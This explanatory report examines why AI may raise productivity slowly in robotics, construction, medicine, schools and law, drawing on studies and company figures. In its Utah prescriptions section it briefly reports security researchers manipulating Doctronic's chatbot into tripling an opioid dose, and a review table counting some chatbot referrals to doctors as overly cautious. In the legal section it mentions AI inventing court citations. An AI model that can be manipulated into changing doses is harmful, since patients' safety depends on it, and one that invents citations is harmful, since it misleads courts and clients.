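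Mistakes also do more damage in physical work. A lawyer can correct a chatbot's draft before anyone relies on it, but a machine moving a steel beam may have to move it correctly the first time. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about a year later.

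Driverless taxis are nevertheless the best evidence that machines can work safely in varied places. City streets are full of cyclists, roadworks and badly parked vans, and nobody redesigned them for robots. Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, anyone could hail one of its cars in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

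By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with the about 58 that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. By the same comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer injuring pedestrians.

These are the company's own calculations, but they use crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can check them. The human figures exclude motorways. Quartz noted that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results don't show how they would perform on an unfamiliar country road. Fatal crashes happen roughly once every 100 million miles of American driving, so even 271 million miles are too few to measure the death rate well.

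Safety doesn't guarantee higher productivity. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. But in the third quarter its cars had a passenger for only 52% of their miles, which is between the rates for Los Angeles taxis and Uber drivers described earlier. The share fell from 59% in the previous quarter, possibly because Waymo added cars faster than customers or was preparing to serve new areas.

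The service also still needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars, and remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides. Removing the driver hasn't yet made Waymo's division of Alphabet profitable. The division, which holds Alphabet's newer businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The loss includes other businesses' results, and much of Waymo's spending is for future growth, so the cost of a ride can't be calculated from these figures.

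### Training data and humanoid robots

Language models learned from text that was already online. There is no comparable store of data on the forces and movements needed to fold a shirt or tighten a bolt. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. In 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its first general model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over one year of continuous work.

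This gap is shrinking quickly in relative terms. In November 2025, another company, Generalist AI, reported that it had collected 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is still only about 31 years' worth, but robots may not need as much data as language models. They can also learn from videos of people and from simulations, although friction and soft materials are hard to simulate accurately. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work. Waymo already does something like this by collecting data during paid rides.

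Humanoid robots will test how far this approach can go, because their makers want them to do many different jobs in places designed for people. Paying customers need a robot to work all day, but a demonstration shows only that it can do a task at least once, sometimes with a person controlling it remotely.

By late 2025, some humanoid robots were working in commercial workplaces, but on narrow tasks. Agility Robotics said its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a GXO logistics warehouse in Georgia since mid-2024. That is roughly 200 a day for the whole installation. Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Over the trial's 11 months, one full-time employee would work about 1,800 hours.

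Robots are becoming cheap. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree launched a small humanoid for $5,900, mainly useful for research and entertainment. But a robot's purchase price often matters less than how much work it does.

### The cost of an hour of robot work

The value of industrial robots installed worldwide has reached a record $16.7 billion, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Its *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024. If both figures cover the same year, the average robot costs about $31,000. Adding the grippers, safety barriers, software and engineering needed for a working system can roughly triple that price, so this example uses $90,000 per system.

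Suppose the system lasts ten years and costs $10,000 a year in maintenance, power and reprogramming. An employee doing the same work costs $30 an hour in wages and benefits. Two formulas then compare them, ignoring interest and taxes:

cost per hour of work replaced = (price ÷ years of life + yearly upkeep) ÷ hours of work replaced per year

payback time in years = price ÷ (hours of work replaced per year × hourly wage − yearly upkeep)

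"Hours of work replaced" accounts for speed and supervision. A robot that runs for 2,000 hours a year at half human speed does the work a person would do in 1,000 hours. If a person has to help it for 200 of the 2,000 hours, it replaces only 800 hours of work.

| Case | Hours replaced per year | Cost per hour | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, one shift | 2,000 | $9.50 | 1.8 years |
| Same, at half the price | 2,000 | $7.25 | 0.9 years |
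| Same, lasting 20 years | 2,000 | $7.25 | 1.8 years |
| Same, two shifts a day | 4,000 | $4.75 | 0.8 years |
| Factory, half speed with some help | 800 | $23.75 | 6.4 years |
| Building site | 500 | $38.00 | 18 years |
| Building site, at half the price | 500 | $29.00 | 9 years |

A robot's cost per hour of work replaced depends most on how many hours it replaces. Doubling the hours halves that cost, while halving the robot's price lowers it by about a quarter. The robot on the building site replaces few hours because workers have to move it, set it up and wait for the site to be ready. It would wear out before paying for itself. Even if the robot were free, upkeep would cost $20 for each hour of work it replaced there.

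A higher wage shortens a robot's payback time as much as a proportional increase in the hours of labor it replaces, but those hours vary more between workplaces than wages do. An electrician might cost twice as much per hour as a warehouse worker, while a robot working two factory shifts replaces eight times as many hours as the one on the building site.

In this example, if better AI made the slow factory robot reliable enough to work at full speed without help, its payback time would fall from 6.4 years to 1.8 at the same price. AI might eventually help construction too, by making a machine quick to set up or able to do several jobs on the same site.

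### Slow replacement and small firms

A company with working equipment has good reason to keep it until it wears out, as factory owners did with their steam engines. The robot figures suggest a similar pace. Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025 but the total grew by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 went out of use, or about 4% of the total. (The federation assumes a fixed working life when it counts robots, so this is an approximation.)

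Slow replacement of equipment doesn't explain construction's slow change well, though. Builders' equipment lost an average of 13.6% of its value a year between 1950 and 2020, compared with 3.7% for capital in the whole economy, according to Goolsbee and Syverson. At those rates, capital loses half its value in about 5 years in construction and 18 years in the economy as a whole. The economy-wide figure includes houses, which last a long time, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But builders have still had time to replace their vans, diggers and tools several times since 1970. They have mostly bought better versions of the same machines, because nobody was selling a machine that could do the rest of the work.

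Replacing equipment is a bigger obstacle in factories, where a new machine has to fit the machines around it. This may be one reason older factories suffered most from adopting AI. Some upgrades avoid the problem. A factory can add a camera to an old production line, or improve robots it already owns by updating their software.

Many physical businesses are also small. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024), Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and co-authors found that smaller American builders are less productive. They estimated that homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they matched manufacturers in size, assuming half the link between size and productivity is causal. They blame land-use rules that keep projects small, which would limit builders' investment in new methods whatever AI could do.

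A small builder may not have enough work to keep a robot busy, but it could hire one when needed, as builders already do with cranes and diggers. A specialist firm could take the robot from site to site. Hiring would make small size less of an obstacle, provided that travel and setup don't take up most of the robot's time.

### Which obstacles are fading

The shortage of training data and the difficulty of varied surroundings are the obstacles shrinking fastest. Driverless taxis have shown that, with enough data and engineering, a machine can be safer than people in a complicated public place. But driving is a single task with a standard vehicle, and Google has been working on it since 2009. Construction involves hundreds of tasks, many of which require hands, so the success of driverless taxis is only moderate evidence that machines will succeed on building sites. Progress in construction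 could still be faster than it was in driving, because developers can start with general AI models that didn't exist in 2009.

Better AI won't remove the need to make and install robots. If the world's stock of industrial robots keeps growing 9% a year and manufacturing employment stays constant, the average country will need about 23 years to reach South Korea's current number of robots per manufacturing worker. Growth could speed up if AI makes robots useful for more jobs, or if robots do more of the building of robots. Factories could expand robot production within a few years, as they have with phones and electric cars, if buyers were confident that the robots would quickly pay for themselves.

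Physical industries will probably change at different times. Warehouses and large factories should gain first, because they can keep machines busy and already have flat floors and repeated tasks. Taxis and lorries could follow within a decade as companies add self-driving vehicles. Construction and repair will probably take longest, because they need more capable robots and a way to keep those robots working for enough hours.

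## Why might regulated industries and in-person services change more slowly?

Software can suggest a diagnosis or draft a will without the machinery that construction requires. But in most places only licensed people may prescribe drugs, insurers decide what they will pay for, and frightened patients may want a doctor in the room. In medicine and law, these barriers have so far limited AI's ability to replace staff more than they have limited how staff use it.

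Several writers think these industries are large enough to hold back the whole economy. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado asked whether AI might change everything except the economy. According to *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he named housing, energy, transport and health as big industries whose main bottlenecks computers and the internet had not affected. In medicine, for example, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 essay *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, arguing that regulation had already made AI illegal in most of the economy.

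These industries are also growing. Manuel Trajtenberg (2017) expected care and teaching to provide most future job growth, although these jobs involve little technology today. Health and social care already account for about one in ten jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Haver Analytics. The United States spends about 18% of its GDP on health.

The argument is right about size, but it is harder to say whether the barriers would block most of AI's gains, because "regulation" covers several different things.

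### Six barriers

| Barrier | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Only doctors and certain other professionals may prescribe drugs | AI doing the task without a licensed person |
| Product approval | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear software that reads medical scans | Selling a tool before its maker has produced evidence |
| Liability | Some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed | Relying on AI alone, even where that is legal |
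| Payment rules | Medicare pays for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading | Earning money from work that AI does by itself |
| Weak competition | A public school keeps most of its pupils whether or not it changes | Losing customers for being slow |
| Staffing minimums | California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general wards | Cutting staff when AI saves time |

Better AI can overcome some of these barriers but not others. A more accurate scan reader has a better chance of approval, and insurers may cover it once they have seen its record. But greater accuracy doesn't change a staffing minimum. Suppose a ward has 20 patients and four nurses, and AI takes over a quarter of the nurses' work. Three nurses could then care for all 20 patients, raising the number of patients per nurse by a third. In California, however, the hospital would still have to employ four.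 Patients might get more attention, but measured output per nurse would stay the same.

Weak competition could also slow change, even where rules don't. In a 2024 column published by Advisor Perspectives, *AI's Effect on the US Economy Will Be Wildly Uneven*, the economist Tyler Cowen expected public agencies, universities, hospitals and charities to face much less pressure to adopt AI than companies in competitive markets. A badly run company in such a market may fold within a few years, while a badly run public agency or university can survive for decades.

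### Automated clinical notes

AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the notes that doctors would otherwise type, avoid nearly every barrier in the table. The doctor corrects and signs each note, so no unlicensed party is practising medicine. American law generally exempts administrative software from medical device approval, and hospitals can pay for scribes from their own budgets without waiting for insurers to create a billing code.

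AI scribes spread within about two years. By June 2025, 63% of American hospitals that used records software from Epic, the largest supplier, had adopted one, according to a study in the *American Journal of Managed Care*.

Doctors find AI scribes a relief. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. On a 400-point workload scale, the scribes lowered doctors' scores by about 40 and 32 points, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study did not assign scribes at random, so some of the improvement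 may reflect enthusiasm for something new.

The evidence that scribes save much time is weaker. In a simulation of primary care, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that note-taking fell from 36.3% of the appointment to 11.2%, but appointments were not significantly shorter. The 2026 review found an average saving in documentation time of about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a range that included no saving. Doctors at The Permanente Medical Group in northern California had used scribes in about 2.6 million appointments by the end of 2024. The group estimated that this saved 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds per appointment.

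The medical use of AI that met the least resistance has improved doctors' workdays but has not yet let them see many more patients, and rules had little to do with that.

### Diagnosis

American law treats medical software differently depending on how much a doctor relies on it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that gives a professional a recommendation can avoid regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and does not primarily rely on it. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still regulates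 tools for time-critical decisions and that its guidance does not cover tools for patients.

The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so its makers need FDA clearance. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes two routes. If a doctor will still read the scan, the maker only has to show that its tool performs as well as others on the market. If no doctor will, the maker must also show that the tool rejects any image it can't reliably read. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few tools to have met the stricter requirement. It can be used only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor.

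Regulatory approval alone may not be enough for clinics to adopt medical AI. Malpractice insurers worry that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients, and one of them, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of the diagnostic program IDx-DR addressed this problem by promising to cover clinics' losses from the program's mistakes.

Doctors are a less reliable safeguard than these rules assume. In a 2004 study, specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those using the prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer. In a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than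 the doctors without it. Written cases leave out most of what makes diagnosis hard, such as getting the history from the patient, but the result suggests that keeping a doctor in charge can also make diagnoses less accurate.

The strongest trial evidence for AI in screening comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group while doing 44% fewer readings. A follow-up published in 2026 found no more cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group than in the other group.

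An American clinic could not copy that saving, because American radiologists usually read mammograms alone. AI would have to replace the only reader, whereas Sweden could drop the second reader within its existing rules. European regulators have also begun to allow AI to report some scans without any radiologist. In September 2026, the company Vara obtained certification to do this for normal breast screens in 32 countries, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. It is not yet clear how many clinics will use it that way.

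Payment rules can also speed up adoption. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying radiologists about $7 extra per screening mammogram if they used an early form of computer-aided detection. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. At seven clinics that adopted it, biopsies rose 20% without finding more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Hospitals can now bill Medicare when AI checks existing chest scans for lung nodules and signs of heart disease, according to *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* (Yesil, 2026). The mammography case suggests that these payments will spread the tools quickly, whether or not patients benefit.

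### Prescriptions in Utah

Strictly speaking, neither state nor federal law allows AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah has an office that can temporarily waive state rules for a specific company, and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. The company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026.

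In a prescription-renewal pilot, a chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It then either recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. The patient pays $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The pilot started with 191 common drugs and no controlled substances, and the chatbot can't change a dose.

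Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when doctors checked every case. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly like this:

| AI's recommendation | Requests | Doctors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | The first doctor agreed in about 66 cases, and a first or second doctor in about 70 |
| Pass to a doctor | 28 | About 19 were right to pass on, and about 9 were overly cautious |

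The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review. A doctor who sees only the information the chatbot gathered may also miss the same thing, so agreement with doctors doesn't prove the chatbot is safe.

How much doctors' time this saves depends almost entirely on how much checking they do. If a renewal normally takes a doctor two minutes and checking the AI's work takes one, checking every case would halve the doctor's time. Checking one case in ten, as Doctronic plans to do in the next phase, would cut it by 95%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs can move to that phase after 250 renewals, if the office approves.

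Utah has also authorised Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and write first prescriptions for it, which KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) called the first such path in any state. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription, one more than an ordinary acne prescription needs. The company can apply for lighter checks after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops.

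In Utah, a licensed doctor's name still goes on every prescription, the companies must carry insurance or cover their own losses, and patients can still sue. The state's waivers last up to 12 months at first and can be extended at most twice. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills that would go further and license the AI systems themselves, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

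Doctors have resisted Utah's AI prescription programme. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking Utah to suspend it, and the state refused, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The board has an interest in protecting its members' work, but its chair, Alan Smith, also objected that the programme's drug list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient's health has changed since the last visit. Security researchers had also got Doctronic's system to triple an opioid dose, though opioids are outside the pilot. Utah has since removed two drugs from the list and created a working group with the board.

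### Radiologists ten years on

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five or ten years. The number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hinton has since said his prediction was only about analysing images.

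Reading images took up just 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. If AI halved that part, it would free 18% of their time, and each radiologist could handle about 22% more work (1 ÷ 0.82). Caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so even a saving that large would not have kept up. (The 36% is an average. Some radiologists teach or carry out procedures, and those who mostly read scans have more to gain or lose.)

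Doctors may also order more scans if scans become cheaper. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were also switching to digital images. It isn't known how much of that growth came from faster readings, but there is little sign that they reduced demand for radiologists.

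The radiologist shortage has other causes. Older people need more scans, and doctors order extra ones because they fear lawsuits, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* also attributes the shortage to a lack of federally funded training places. Pay is high partly because radiologists must have a licence and few people can get one.

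The ten-year record of AI in radiology also mostly reflects weak tools. Until recently, each program looked for one condition in one kind of scan, and accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points at an unfamiliar hospital. Newer models cover much more. In September 2026, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a general model (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). In November, it gave priority status to software that drafts whole reports, according to the company's announcement (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The radiologist Wendie Berg expects autonomous AI, together with pay tied to volume, to bring "dramatic shifts in compensation" for breast specialists (Diagnostic Imaging, *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?*, 2026).

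### Schools

Education ranked among the leading industries for AI use in the Census survey. But the survey covers businesses, so its education figures mostly reflect private schools, colleges, tutors and training companies, and provide little information about the public schools that most American children attend.

In a Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, 60% of public school teachers had used AI for work in the 2024–25 school year, and those who used it weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. That time may improve lessons or let teachers go home earlier, but schools need as many teachers as before because each class still needs one. Schools can't always make classes larger, either. Florida's constitution, for example, caps core classes at 18 pupils in the earliest grades.

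In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These are among the few rules in this section that forbid people to use AI at all, and they are hard to enforce when students use their phones at home.

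The research partly supports the districts. A Stanford review, which Education Week described in November 2026, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In an earlier experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different tools for practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly, but scored 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm.

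A school's product is what its pupils learn to do. An AI that writes text in seconds would raise productivity in a marketing agency but could lower it in a classroom, where pupils need to practise writing. Schools would therefore have a reason to adopt AI slowly even if they were all private, faced strong competition and had no protective rules.

Even large improvements might not show up in national economic statistics. The US national accounts measure the output of most public education by its cost, so if pupils learned twice as much from the same staff, measured output would not rise.

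### Legal advice

American states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers, and most count legal advice on a particular person's situation as practice. A company may sell a blank will or explain what a will is, but it takes a legal risk if its software tells a customer what to write in the will. The rule also applies to people. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits in New York. A federal judge allowed it in 2022, but an appeals court threw out that ruling in September 2025.

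England restricts far less legal work. Only six activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorisation, and anyone may give general legal advice. In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to pursue unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the courts. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work, as doctors do in Utah.

These limits may matter most for people who can't get a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Software that advised them would take little work away from lawyers. In practice, many of them can already ask a general chatbot, which will usually answer with a disclaimer that it isn't a lawyer.

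Lawyers are free to use AI, though courts have fined some for filing citations it invented, so careful firms check everything it produces. The bigger obstacle inside firms may be hourly billing. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour earns $2,000 less if AI cuts a ten-hour job to five, while a lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same for less work. Clients can remove this obstacle by negotiating fixed fees, which requires no legislation.

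### Why finance adopted AI anyway

Regulation in general does not seem to slow adoption. Banks and insurers are heavily regulated, yet they have been near the top of the adoption rankings since the first computers.

The kind of regulation explains much of the difference in how quickly regulated industries change. Financial rules mostly apply to the firm and its results. An American lender may not discriminate and must give rejected applicants specific reasons, but the law doesn't require a licensed person to make the decision. Lenders have used automated systems to assess mortgages since the 1990s. A registered investment advisory firm can let software manage its customers' savings. Finance does reserve a few tasks for people (a qualified supervisor must approve most of a brokerage's advertising, for example), but it has nothing like medicine's rule that a doctor must prescribe. Heavy regulation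 also creates a lot of paperwork, which AI handles well.

Finance is also more competitive than schools or hospitals, so its example can't show whether the type of rule or the pressure from rivals matters more.

Finance leads in AI adoption, but in Yu and colleagues' study of annual reports, large banks were less likely than large health care companies to have AI in full production, though the health care group includes medical device makers. Neither adoption nor depth of use closely matches how heavily an industry is regulated.

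Rules that require a person to sign off on work limit productivity only by the time the checking takes. If demand is growing, as in radiology, the same staff can use AI to serve more people, so output per worker rises without anyone losing a job. Staffing minimums are much stricter because they cap the number of people each worker can serve, regardless of what AI can do. Andreessen confuses these two kinds of rules when he claims that AI is illegal in most of the economy, and he ignores the many tasks that no rule covers.

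### When the person is part of the service

Some customers want a human even when a machine would do the job equally well. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free stress assessment. When students were told a doctor would do it, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when they were told a computer would do it with the same accuracy. People seemed to fear that a computer would fail to account for what was special about them.

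In a larger field experiment, Luo and colleagues (2019) arranged for a Chinese financial company to call more than 6,200 customers about loans. Chatbots sold as well as skilled staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, sales fell by about 80%.

People also value sympathy more when they think it comes from a human. In nine studies by Rubin and colleagues (2025), people received AI-written replies to their personal troubles. Those who were told a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic than the others did. Some participants were willing to wait much longer for a human reply.

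But the preference for dealing with a human can disappear or reverse. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. When applicants could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% chose the AI. In San Francisco, riders paid an average of $20.43 for a Waymo trip in spring 2025, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to the price-comparison company Obi. Novelty probably explains some of the difference, but at least some people will pay extra to ride without a driver.

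Robots have had mixed results in hospitality, for practical reasons. The Henn na Hotel in Japan opened in 2015 with robots at reception and in the rooms, and by early 2019 it had removed more than half of its 243 robots. They kept breaking down or creating work for the staff, and one woke guests by mistaking their snoring for a question. These failures make the hotel a weak test of whether guests want human company.

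How long such preferences last depends on where they come from. Distrust of a machine's competence should fade as people use it and hear from others who have. The studies from 2019 also involved much weaker AI. Habit shapes preferences too. New Jersey bans drivers from pumping their own petrol, and in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll 73% of residents said they preferred it that way, although drivers in almost every other state manage without attendants. Surveys about whether people want a human teacher or receptionist may largely measure what respondents are used to, and they rarely include a price.

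Customers' preference for human providers is likely to last longer where they want another person's attention or effort. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for two decades, but people still watch humans play. A lonely patient may value a nurse's visit because the nurse chose to come. Young children need adults who can pick them up, and better robots could meet only part of that need.

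In in-person services, AI can still help with tasks that don't require human contact. Suppose a therapist spends 30 hours a week with clients and 10 on notes, scheduling and billing. If AI did all the administrative work and the therapist spent those 10 hours with clients, output would rise by a third. After that, the therapist could see more people in a 40-hour week only by giving each of them less time.

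## Does AI differ from the internet in ways that would spread its effects more widely?

AI can do some of the work itself, whereas the internet moved information between people who still did the work. This gives AI several ways to affect industries that the internet changed little, though the evidence on them is mixed. AI reaches further into health care and education than the internet did, but firms still have to reorganise to benefit from it, and faster research has so far produced more ideas than laboratories can test. The most dramatic possibility, robots that build more robots, depends on AI that does not exist yet.

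| Route | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work itself | AI can finish tasks that take up much of the staff's time outside information-heavy industries | Output per hour rises in hospitals or building firms as AI takes over tasks |
| Reorganising gets cheaper | Programming and expert advice were the main costs | Small firms and slow industries catch up in deep use of AI |
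| Research produces better products for other industries | Testing and approval keep up with new ideas | More tested products each year, then faster growth among the firms that buy them |
| Robots build robots | AI can do nearly all human work, and owners reinvest most of the output | The number of robots doubles every year or two |

### Doing the work itself

The internet could send a scan to a radiologist in another city, who still had to read it, whereas AI can read the scan. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024) points out that older software needed precise, step-by-step instructions, while modern AI learns from examples. Learning from examples removes the main limit on computers in Autor, Levy and Murnane's account.

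Most of the tasks that AI can newly do involve words, images and judgement, and information-heavy industries have the most of those tasks, so the gains may not spread more evenly. Ben-Ishai and colleagues, who work for Google, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate a quarter of American work tasks, including 46% in administrative occupations and 44% in legal ones. Goldman Sachs put the figure for construction at 6%. On those estimates, AI would widen the gap between law firms and builders.

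The argument is stronger for health care, education and government, where much of the work is professional judgement and paperwork. The internet helped doctors look things up, but AI can also write their notes and suggest diagnoses. Health care's move from below average to slightly above average in the adoption rankings is consistent with this difference. Licences and staffing rules still limit how far AI can replace people there.

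### Cheaper reorganisation

A small wholesaler that wanted to take orders online in 2000 had to find specialists to connect its website to its stock records. Today the owner of such a firm can describe the job in plain English, and an AI agent can write much of the code. If a shortage of specialists was the main obstacle for these firms, small businesses and those far from big cities should gain the most from AI, and its gains should not be concentrated as the internet's were.

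But technical work was only a small part of the cost of co-invention in large firms. In the 1990s, hardware made up less than 4% of the start-up cost of a typical enterprise resource planning system, and software another 16%, according to figures cited by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt. Most of the remaining 80% went to redesigning the business and training staff. AI can now do some of the work consultants charged for, such as mapping how orders move through a company, but it can't make suppliers accept a new data format or settle which manager loses a department.

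OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and they work directly with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives this as an example of developers helping customers through early adoption. AI did reach farms in this case, but a chatbot subscription was not enough to get it there. The newsletter also gives the more discouraging example of American air traffic controllers, who still use technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

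The adoption figures described earlier do not yet show slower firms catching up. But agents that can finish a long task unsupervised are still new, so these figures are weak evidence of what agents will do for small firms.

### From research to farms and hospitals

AI could also change an industry that barely uses it. If AI helps researchers develop a better seed, farmers who plant it can benefit without using AI themselves. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious version of this idea, in which AI becomes an "invention of a method of invention" and raises productivity growth for a long time.

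AI is already being used in physical industries such as farming. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. The date matters because seed planted too early dies if the rain stops. In an earlier experiment in 250 villages in Telangana, farmers who received conventional forecasts of when the rains were likely to start changed how much land they planted. Better forecasts can therefore affect planting decisions, though it is harder to establish how much the 2025 messages raised harvests.

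Drugs take longer to develop, even with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design a molecule against it, to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks, while it fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Only 18 people received that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to naming a drug candidate, but more than four years later the drug still needed larger trials.

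The forecasts spread quickly because they were information, and farmers already had phones to receive them. A drug, a battery or a new alloy has to be tested physically and then manufactured, and AI speeds up those stages much less.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for their September 2026 study. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

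Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to almost a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

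Checking AI's work also uses up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left. In mathematics, checking may mean running a proof through a computer, but in biology it often means doing the experiment, which is itself the bottleneck.

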